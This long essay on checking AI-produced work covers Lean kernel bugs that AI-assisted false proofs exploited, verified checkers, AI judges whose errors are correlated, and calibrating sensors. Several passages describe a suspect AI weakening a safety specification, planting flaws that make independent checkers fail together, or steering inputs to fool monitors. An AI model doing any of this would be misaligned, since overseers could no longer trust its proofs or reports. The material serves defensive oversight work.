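In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separately written checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of nested definition. nanoda checked that part but had a different flaw, and the disproof used that part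 to hold an expression that exploited nanoda's flaw.

nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, but Kumar's proof passed a version that was a week old. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report of theirs.

Other faults were found that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding another kernel bug a few days before Kumar's publication. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists problems that OpenAI's internal models helped find or exploit, along with faults in the software underneath the kernel.

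| Fault | Location | Would another checker have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested definition | Kernel | Yes, but the false proof also exploited a bug in an old version of nanoda |
| Wrong test of whether an expression is a proposition | Kernel | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| Stored comparisons whose result depended on their order | Kernel | Yes: nanoda rejected both of the exploits |
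| Overflowing counter that corrupted memory | Lean's runtime | Yes: nanoda doesn't use that runtime |
| Errors in old versions of an arithmetic library | GMP library | Yes, if the other checker doesn't use GMP |

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design is partly to blame. Some proof assistants use a feature of their programming language to ensure that only the kernel can create a theorem, so they never need to store a complete proof. Others, including Lean, store the whole proof. Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that such systems end up with too much in the kernel, and that their developers justify the burden by saying that an independent checker can recheck the stored proof. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

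Three weeks later, the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 reported a similar case, in which an OpenAI agent had written two false proofs based on the comparison bug and nanoda rejected both. OpenAI already knew about the bug, so nanoda didn't discover it. But anyone who had checked either proof with both programs would have known that something was wrong.

The display can also mislead a user even when the kernel is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor putting blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The fault was in a function that cuts up strings, and the company found it while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6.

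It is unclear whether AI systems use such bugs to cheat without being asked to. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he hasn't seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. Still, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. This is a sensible precaution because the inspector doesn't know what the AI intends, and the extra checking takes little effort.

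Lean's developers have also encouraged people to write more checkers. By late November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test bench, was running 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one of the proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, although the tests can only cover tricks that somebody has already thought of.

### Can a checker prove itself sound?

The inspector might want a proof that the kernel itself is correct. Such a proof is limited by a result of Kurt Gödel's from 1931, that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

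In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison got around this by doing the proof in a slightly stronger logic than the one being examined. First he weakened the logic under examination by removing its axiom that an infinite set exists, and proved in ordinary HOL Light that the weaker logic was consistent. Then he kept all of HOL Light's logic and added an axiom to the system doing the proving, which gave it a larger universe of sets and let him prove that ordinary HOL Light was consistent.

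Harrison's proof does little to settle philosophical doubts, because someone who doubts HOL Light's axioms has no reason to accept a stronger one. Its practical value is in finding mistakes, since a programmer who had written an inference rule incorrectly could not complete the proof, however strong the extra axiom. The proof covered a detailed but imperfect model of the kernel and left out how the kernel introduces new definitions.

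*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a checker of this kind for Lean, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, just as Harrison assumed an extra axiom. In November 2026, when Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

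An AI had therefore built the instrument that people used to check an AI's work. The builder doesn't need to be trustworthy here, because Claude's proof about con-leche passes Lean's official kernel, which existed before con-leche did. A false proof would have had to exploit a bug in that kernel, and the Kernel Arena shows that nanoda also accepts con-leche's formal development. People still need to confirm that the theorem about con-leche means what its name suggests, but that takes far less reading than checking the whole program.

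An inspector who only wants to know that a system is safe often needs to assume only that the logic is consistent, not that everything it proves is true. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a safety claim often has the form "at no step does the program break the rule", where a computer can check any single step. Suppose a logic proves a claim of this form, but the claim is false. Then the program breaks the rule at some step, say step 5,000. The logic can prove this too, by calculating the first 5,000 steps, so it proves both the claim and its opposite, which a consistent logic can't do.

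### The compiler beneath the kernel

con-leche's proof covers its source code, and a compiler still has to translate that code. De Moura says that any remaining errors are most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime. To reduce the risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to be in Rust's as well, so an inspector can run both.

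The verified compiler CompCert deals with the problem more directly. It compiles C and has a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Every compiler silently produced wrong code at some point, but CompCert's errors were outside its verified parts. After the developers fixed them, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong code from CompCert.

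One of CompCert's errors shows how a valid proof can rest on an inaccurate description. The formal model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced instructions that were correct under the model but that no real PowerPC could run. The assembler happened to reject them.

CompCert doesn't fully escape Thompson's attack either. Its proof is about its source code, which an ordinary compiler turns into an executable. The developers of CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the language ML, avoided using an ordinary compiler for this by running CakeML on its own source code inside a proof assistant. Each step of the translation was a logical deduction, so the result was machine code and a theorem about that exact machine code. An ordinary compiler did build the proof assistant, but an attacker there would have to corrupt a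 chain of logical deductions without causing any of them to fail, which is much harder than adding a line to a login program.

Others have since used CakeML to build Candle, a version of HOL Light whose proof of correctness extends down to the kernel's machine code. Someone using Candle doesn't have to trust the compiler, though they still need a processor that works as its formal model describes. The plant probably doesn't need this much protection, because its AI didn't help build any of these compilers.

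### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The plant is more likely to go wrong because of a flawed statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that a kernel checks only proofs, so a valid proof may establish something other than what its author claims. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, calls it particularly insidious when a language model rewrites a problem into something easier and proves that instead, without showing that the two are the same.

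Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for catching such substitutions. Someone the inspector trusts writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement but no proof. The suspect author submits a "solution" file that should contain the same statement and a proof. The tool builds the solution in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because Lean files can run programs when Lean processes them. It then checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The inspector mustn't open the suspect's file in Lean beforehand, because that file could alter the challenge.

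The tool works only if the challenge leaves nothing important for the solver to define. In an example from its documentation, the challenge asks the solver to choose a statement and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The person setting the challenge hopes for "true" or "false", but the solver can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the kernel will accept the proof because every statement is equivalent to itself. The plant's engineers would make the same mistake if they wrote "pressure never exceeds 10 bar" and let the AI define "pressure", because the AI could define it as the half-second average.

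A theorem can also be true only because its conditions can never all hold. Suppose the AI proves that the pressure stays below 10 bar whenever eight conditions hold, but two of the conditions contradict each other. The theorem is correct but gives no information about the reactor. To guard against this, the proofs about graphics processors include a second theorem for every program, showing that at least one concrete case meets all the conditions.

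Checking a statement properly can take expert work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a proof for which AI agents wrote all the Lean code. The team used a comparator and ran hundreds of automatic checks for unwanted axioms and missing steps. They then audited the main statement and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's most basic terms, with help from an author of the original mathematical paper. Software could not have done this audit, because only people knew what the original theorem was supposed to mean.

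### Where verified systems fail

Studies of verified software suggest that faults tend to occur outside the parts that were proved. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that let several computers work together reliably. It found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified code and the unverified code that connected it to the network and disk. The rest were in specifications and verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

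This is good evidence that verification works on what it covers. It also shows that the inspector should look for errors at the boundary of what was verified. At the plant, that boundary includes the code that passes sensor readings to the controller, which could swap two channels or convert a unit incorrectly without affecting any proof.

People can disagree about whether a bug is in the verified part of a system. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes a dispute over five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and Symbolic Software disagreed. The account comes from one party to an angry argument, but a customer with a vulnerable library might not care much who was right. A certificate should list which files a proof covers and which it doesn't, so that nobody has to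 settle the question after an accident.

With AI, proofs can take much less human labor to write. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years, whereas Claude wrote con-leche's consistency proof with one person supervising.

A proof that is easy to check can still be narrow. Suppose an AI proves that a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided that only one thread (one sequence of instructions) is running. Under those conditions, the proof rules out a common and dangerous type of fault, but it doesn't show what happens with larger inputs or several threads, or whether the library gives the right answers. Because these limits are easy to state and check, the proof is more useful than a broader claim that nobody can state precisely.

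Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) makes a similar judgement about AI-written mathematics. OpenAI released 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and has since retracted three because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. But the post warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody has yet done these systematically for OpenAI's collection.

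### When the AI also writes the specification

Guaranteed-safe AI depends on a world model, a specification and a proof. An AI may draft all three, so anyone using the approach needs to know how much of that work a small proof checker can verify.

| What the AI wrote | What the kernel checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every step | Nothing, if the kernel is sound |
| Specification | That it is a well-formed statement | Whether it rules out everything the owner considers unsafe |
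| World model | That its definitions are well-formed | Whether the reactor behaves as it predicts |
| Formal version of the controller | That the proof applies to it | Whether it matches the program that runs |

The proof is therefore the safest part to delegate to a suspect AI. The specification is the most dangerous, because it is short, looks authoritative and determines what everything else means. Even an AI that isn't hostile can write a weak one. If it has trouble proving that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar, it might add an assumption that valves take at least a second to move. The assumption looks harmless and the proof succeeds, but the model no longer includes pressure spikes that last a fifth of a second.

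This matters for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, because its current plan has AI agents model critical systems as well as verify them. The plan seems realistic, since few engineers can write formal models and the shortage has held verification back for decades. But the larger the AI-drafted model, the more the guarantee depends on material that a proof checker can't check.

Critics doubt that anyone could build adequate models for the most serious threats. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world. For example, to guarantee that an AI's output could never help someone create a dangerous virus, people would need a far more detailed model of human biology than they are likely to have soon. He doesn't expect better AI to solve this, because much of the necessary data is missing.

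Supporters reply that a model needn't be complete. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues allow for models that include uncertainty and for probabilistic guarantees. An engineer who doesn't know exactly how fast a reaction runs can give a range, and the proof then has to hold for the whole range. This is a good answer for known uncertainty, but it doesn't help with the plant's missing side reaction, because nobody would have given a range for a reaction that wasn't in the model.

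The two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Chemical engineers have good equations for pressure, and a plant has a limited number of valves and pipes. Nobody has comparable equations for what a persuasive chatbot might lead its users to do. Dickson's objection is much stronger for the chatbot, and a formal guarantee would probably have to cover something narrower, such as which files and network connections the chatbot can use.

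The reactor's engineers can take precautions that a kernel can't. They can write the requirement themselves, before the AI starts, in terms of the physical pressure at each instant. They can ask the AI to list every assumption in its theorem, and require a concrete example that satisfies all of them. They can also test the specification on invented logs that ought to fail. For example, a log in which the pressure reaches 10.6 bar for a fifth of a second should count as a violation, but it will pass the AI's specification, which refers to the half-second average.

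Testing the world model is harder, because invented logs can't show how the real reactor behaves. The engineers could use the model to predict the results of experiments before running them, preferably experiments the AI didn't choose. If the predictions are wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. If they are right, the engineers can be somewhat more confident in the model, provided that the readings they compared it with didn't come from the AI's own sensor.

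## How independent are two separately built checkers?

Rebuilding a tool, reading its source code and checking a proof each miss some kinds of fault, so an inspector might use several checks. When the checkers are made differently, so that a single fault is unlikely to defeat them all, engineers call this diverse redundancy. If each of two checkers passes 1 in 100 unsafe controllers, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will pass only 1 in 10,000.

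Separately built checkers often make related mistakes. In a common-cause failure, several checkers fail together because they share a source of error. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate. They wanted to know whether software had the same problem. Some engineers were already using N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of the same program and a voting system compares the results. Its advocates expected the teams to make unrelated mistakes, but nobody had properly tested this.

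### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write the same program separately. It had to read simulated radar data, evaluate 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

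Students wrote 27 programs. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

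About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and other students checked for only one of these. The students' teachers didn't cause the shared faults, since all those Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities.

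Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Knight and Leveson later found that many joint failures came from faults in different parts of the programs that the same awkward inputs triggered. Conversely, four programs contained the cosine mistake, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight tests.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said its programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA study, teams had written flight-control software in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

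Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make programs fail together. UCLA had published no failure rates for the six programs. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, so the teams had less freedom to write different programs.

The evidence favors Knight and Leveson. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) examined 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also found that the programs did not fail independently. Its co-authors included John Kelly, who had been among Knight and Leveson's critics.

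Knight and Leveson never claimed that extra versions were useless, though people have often cited their work as if they had. Their reply compares the average failure rates of single programs with those of groups of three that decide by majority vote:

| Experiment | Programs | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| Eckhardt and colleagues | 20 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
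| Kelly's earlier UCLA experiment | 18 | 27% | 20% |

Kelly's row is not really comparable with the others, because Kelly used only 100 inputs and may have chosen difficult ones. In the two large experiments, voting reduced failures by factors of about 17 and 30, a substantial gain but much less than independence would have given. Given the individual failure rates in Knight and Leveson's experiment, three independent programs would have failed about once in a million tests, but the real groups failed about 40 times.

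These figures are also averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An inspector at the chemical plant has one particular pair of checkers, which could be much worse than average.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why keeping teams apart isn't enough to make their checkers fail independently. Among all the checkers that competent teams might build to the same specification, let θ(*x*) be the fraction that would fail on input *x*. θ(*x*) measures how difficult the input is.

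Suppose the inspector picks two of these checkers at random, without letting the choice of one affect the choice of the other. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². In use, nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. By the definition of variance:

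P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the two checkers failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of their mean failure probability. The true probability is that square plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. Since a variance can't be negative, the true probability is never lower than independence would predict, and it is equal only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult.

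The size of the difference depends on how concentrated the failures are. Every checker in the following table fails on 1% of inputs overall:

| Where the checkers fail | Two both fail | Three all fail |
|---|---|---|
| On any input, 1% of the time | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| On 10% of inputs, 10% of the time | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| On 2% of inputs, half the time | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 |
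| On 1% of inputs, every time | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

In the row where failures fall on 2% of inputs, the mean of θ² is 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.005, which is 50 times the figure for independent failures. If one checker fails, the input must be hard, so the other checker has a 50% chance of failing on it too. This is true even if the teams never communicated, copied each other or learned from the same textbook.

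For scripts that analyse the plant's logs, the hard inputs are probably spikes, gaps and stuck readings. Two scripts could agree on years of uneventful logs and still both be wrong about a week that contains these faults.

The inspector can't calculate the variance from a single pair of scripts, because estimating θ for an input takes many separately built checkers. Testing the pair as a unit is more practical. Littlewood and colleagues give how many failure-free tests would justify 99% confidence in a given failure rate. About 4,600 tests would support a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 would support 1 in 10,000. The plant's owner would therefore need about 46,000 realistic logs with known answers before claiming the 1 in 10,000 rate that comes from multiplying 1% by 1%.

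Life-critical software must have a very low failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separately built programs fail independently at that level of reliability, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

### Making checkers different on purpose

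Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the teams differed only by chance. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), considered what happens if a manager makes them use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

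Covariance, unlike variance, can be negative. Suppose method A produces scripts that miss half of all brief spikes, and method B produces scripts that miss half of all slow drifts. If each problem occurs in 2% of logs and the two never occur in the same log, each script misses a problem in 1% of logs, but the two scripts never fail on the same log. The covariance is −1 in 10,000, which exactly cancels the product of the two average miss rates. The pair therefore does better than independent checkers, which would both fail on 1 in 10,000 logs.

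It would be unwise to count on a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. It was negative in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted the errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative value in a real application. They do expect two different methods to do better than the same method used twice, as long as the methods are about equally good. If method B is much worse than method A, using A twice may be safer than using each once.

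Keeping teams apart can also restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way of catching mistaken requirements. Boeing decided against diverse software for flight control on the 777 for this reason, although Airbus had used it on the A320. The plant could copy Knight and Leveson's compromise, in which programmers emailed their questions and everyone received the answer if a question revealed a flaw in the specification.

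### AI models make the same mistakes

AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with them again. Developers also use panels of AI models, usually called judges, to grade other models' work. Both practices are more useful if different models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. One set of 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each, so two models that were both wrong would have chosen the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies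 and had different architectures.

If a model judging another model's answer would give the same wrong answer itself, it marks that answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel loses this way. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

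*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 at that correlation. The panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 29 of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People disagree about many of these questions, so some of the "errors" are debatable, but Kohli found a similar loss of independence when the models had to choose the better of two responses.

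Better models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model chose the better response 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, the three models provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

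Adding weaker models helped. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. A rough calculation shows what this would mean for an inspector who accepts a result only if both judges approve it. If judges with error rates *a* and *b* have errors with correlation ρ, both are wrong at this rate:

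*ab* + ρ√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]

| Judges | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models, each wrong 8% of the time | 4.8% | 6% |
| One leading model and one open-weight model that is wrong 34% of the time | 3.6% | 35% |

The much less accurate partner leaves fewer errors undetected because it makes different mistakes. But people would have to settle more than a third of the cases. That would be too expensive for ranking chatbots, though it might be acceptable for a certificate that an owner needs once a year.

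### Judges that favour their own family

A judge can also be too generous to models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but 67% of a more capable Llama model's. The researchers also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

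This bias is easy to mismeasure, since a judge may favour its own family because that family really is better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided the problem by keeping the candidate fixed and changing the judge. They used four open-weight model families and 9,312 judgments, and no model judged its own work. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Much of the effect seemed to come from judges preferring text that they would have been likely to produce themselves.

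The bias doesn't appear everywhere. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared a GPT judge with a Gemini judge and found no consistent advantage for either family. The researchers used the lower of the two scores for each example so that neither judge could inflate a result alone, which is a sensible rule for safety tests as well.

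A second model is better at checking a judge model if the two come from different families. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) describes a test in which misleading appeals to authority reduced a Qwen judge's accuracy to 66.5%. An auditor from the same family raised it to 74%. A GPT auditor did better than the Qwen auditor on three of the four kinds of bias in the study.

### Claude Opus 4.8 and its evaluators

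Anthropic relied heavily on related models when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The previous version, Opus 4.7, summarised the new model's training transcripts so that Anthropic could screen them for worrying behaviour. It also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Anthropic also ran about 2,600 automated audit sessions on the new model. The investigators were Claude Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

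Anthropic acknowledged that the constitution scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases. As with Opus 4.6, it checked for favouritism by changing the label on the work, and concluded that favouritism did not greatly affect the scores. But that check can't detect mistakes that both models make, so their agreement may show only that models in the same family are consistent with each other.

A related model can still be a useful critic. Mythos Preview read a near-final draft of the system card and pointed out that no evaluation tested for gaming of the training process. The UK's AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also ran their own tests, though on fewer scenarios. The scores still deserve less confidence than the same scores from unrelated judges, though nothing here is evidence that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

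Replacing Opus 4.7 with a leading model from another company would remove the family bias but, given what Hossain and colleagues found, would probably leave most of the shared mistakes. They recommend first running the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers to find which mistakes the judges share. For Opus 4.8, that would mean having people label a random sample of transcripts.

### When a designer arranges the failure

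The correlations above describe accidental failures, and a capable designer could make joint failures much more common. Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over the inputs that occur in ordinary use, but a plant's controller influences which inputs occur. Suppose that checkers fail half the time on 2% of inputs and never on the rest. A controller that produced one of those inputs in every test would raise the chance that two checkers both fail from 1 in 200 to 1 in 4, even if it knew nothing about the particular checkers.

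A controller that knew which inputs made both checkers fail could do better still, because a program that fails on an input will normally fail on it every time. Two of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together on 325 of the million test inputs. A random input therefore had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of defeating both, but anyone with a list of those 325 could defeat both whenever they liked.

A designer with access to the checkers could also add flaws that make both fail in the same case. The AI at the plant could give the sensor and the script different weaknesses that both hide the same spike. Tests on ordinary logs might show no correlation between their errors, because neither flaw would have any effect until the spike occurred.

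Monitoring the correlation between judges doesn't reliably reveal shared failures. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately made judges fail together, the average correlation rose if most of the panel was affected. If a smaller group was affected, it could fall even as the panel's majority decisions became less reliable.

Choosing checkers that the designer can't predict is a better defence, as it is when investigators choose a second compiler for diverse double-compiling. Suppose the designer can corrupt three of ten suitable checkers. If it knows which two the inspectors will use, it can corrupt both. If the inspectors draw two at random after the controller is finished, the chance that both are corrupt is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7%.

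The voting rule matters too. If the inspectors draw three of the ten checkers and accept a majority verdict, corrupt checkers control the result 18% of the time. If all three have to pass the controller, that falls to 0.8%. Aircraft use majority voting because they have to keep flying when one computer fails, but certification can wait while people investigate a disagreement. The stricter rule will hold up more safe controllers. Random selection also loses its value if the same AI wrote all ten checkers.

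### Which differences help most

Superficial differences between AI judges do very little to make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found that, on their main set of questions, judges given the same style of prompt were no more alike in their errors than judges given different styles. Two judges whose training differed only in its random starting point had more errors in common than the average pair of different models.

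Choosing another developer helps against favouritism and forces a designer to influence two organisations instead of one. It helps less against honest mistakes. In the same study, the average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

Training two checkers on different data should make them more independent than getting them from different companies, but this is hard to test because developers rarely disclose their training data. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A model trained on another's output can also pick up its traits, so a record of a checker's origins should include the models that helped produce its training data.

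Giving the second checker a different method probably makes it more independent than any change of model would. A proof checker, a script that analyses logs and an engineer who reads the code are likely to find different things difficult, which makes joint failure less likely under Littlewood and Miller's formula. But the methods have to be really different. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

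For the plant, a gauge that works on a different physical principle should help most, because every check on the log depends on what the sensor recorded. An old mechanical gauge has no software, and the AI had no part in designing it. If it had a second pointer that stays at the highest pressure reached, and responded quickly enough, it would have shown 10.6 bar after the spike. Littlewood and colleagues warn that different instruments don't make the software that processes their readings independent, so the inspector should read the dial in person and not send its reading through the AI's script.

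## How can a sensor be tested when its designer is suspect?

A mechanical gauge that the inspector reads in person keeps the AI's software out of the measurement, but someone still has to check whether the gauge is accurate. Engineers calibrate an instrument by applying a known value and recording the reading. For pressure, they can use a deadweight tester, in which weights press on a piston that floats on oil. Pressure is force divided by area, so a piston of one square centimetre needs a load of about 10.2 kilograms to produce 10 bar.

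The weights and the piston need calibrating too. A laboratory compares them with more accurate ones, and a national institute compares those with its own standards. A measurement is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of comparisons connects it to a reference standard, with a stated uncertainty at each step. The plant's AI did not help define the kilogram or the metre, so traceability gives the inspector an outside reference that is hard to find in software.

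A deadweight tester holds the pressure steady. The AI's sensor averages over half a second, and the average of a steady 10 bar is 10 bar, so the sensor could receive a flawless, fully traceable calibration certificate. To find the fault, a technician would have to apply a pressure that changes quickly.

### Finding errors without a reference

Engineers can find some errors without an accurate reference. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys ways to do this when measuring the size and shape of parts. A classic example is the three-plate method, which craftsmen use to make flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy. They coat one plate with dye, press another against it, and scrape away the high spots that the dye reveals. They repeat this with each pairing of the three plates until every pair touches everywhere.

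Two plates that match may not be flat, because one could be slightly domed and the other slightly hollow. Craftsmen therefore use a third plate and work until every pair matches. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the heights of the three plates above perfect flatness at the points that meet, then:

*a* + *b* = 0

*b* + *c* = 0

*c* + *a* = 0

Both *a* and *c* equal −*b*, so they equal each other. Since they also add up to zero, both must be zero, and so must *b*, which means all three plates are flat.

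The algebra assumes that the same points meet in every pairing. But turning a plate over to face another one swaps its left and right sides. Three plates with the same twist, each with two diagonally opposite corners high and the other two low, could then match in every pairing. Giving one plate a quarter turn exposes the twist, because its high corners then meet the other plate's high corners.

Reversal is another way to manage without a reference. Suppose a machine slides a probe along a straightedge, a bar that is meant to be straight. At one point the probe reads 5 micrometres, which combines the bar's error, *s*, with the machine's error, *m*. The engineer turns the bar over and measures the same edge from the opposite side, so that the machine's error counts the other way, and the probe reads 1 micrometre:

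*s* + *m* = 5

*s* − *m* = 1

Adding the equations gives *s* = 3, and subtracting them gives *m* = 2. The trade magazine Cutting Tool Engineering describes the same method for checking whether a machine's movements are square to each other. The American Society for Precision Engineering teaches versions for flatness, level and angle. Most of these need only simple algebra and trigonometry.

The plant's engineers could swap two pressure sensors between two points on the vessel while the pressure is steady. Comparing their readings at the same point gives the difference between their errors, but not the size of either error. If both sensors read 0.5 bar low, they would agree, and repeated swaps would not reveal this common-cause failure.

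### Sensors that recognise a calibration

These methods work only if the errors stay the same from one set-up to the next. If the straightedge warms up between readings and its error grows from 3 micrometres to 4, the probe will read 5 and then 2. The engineer will calculate errors of 3.5 and 1.5 micrometres, neither of which is right for the first reading. Careful engineers control the temperature and repeat the measurements.

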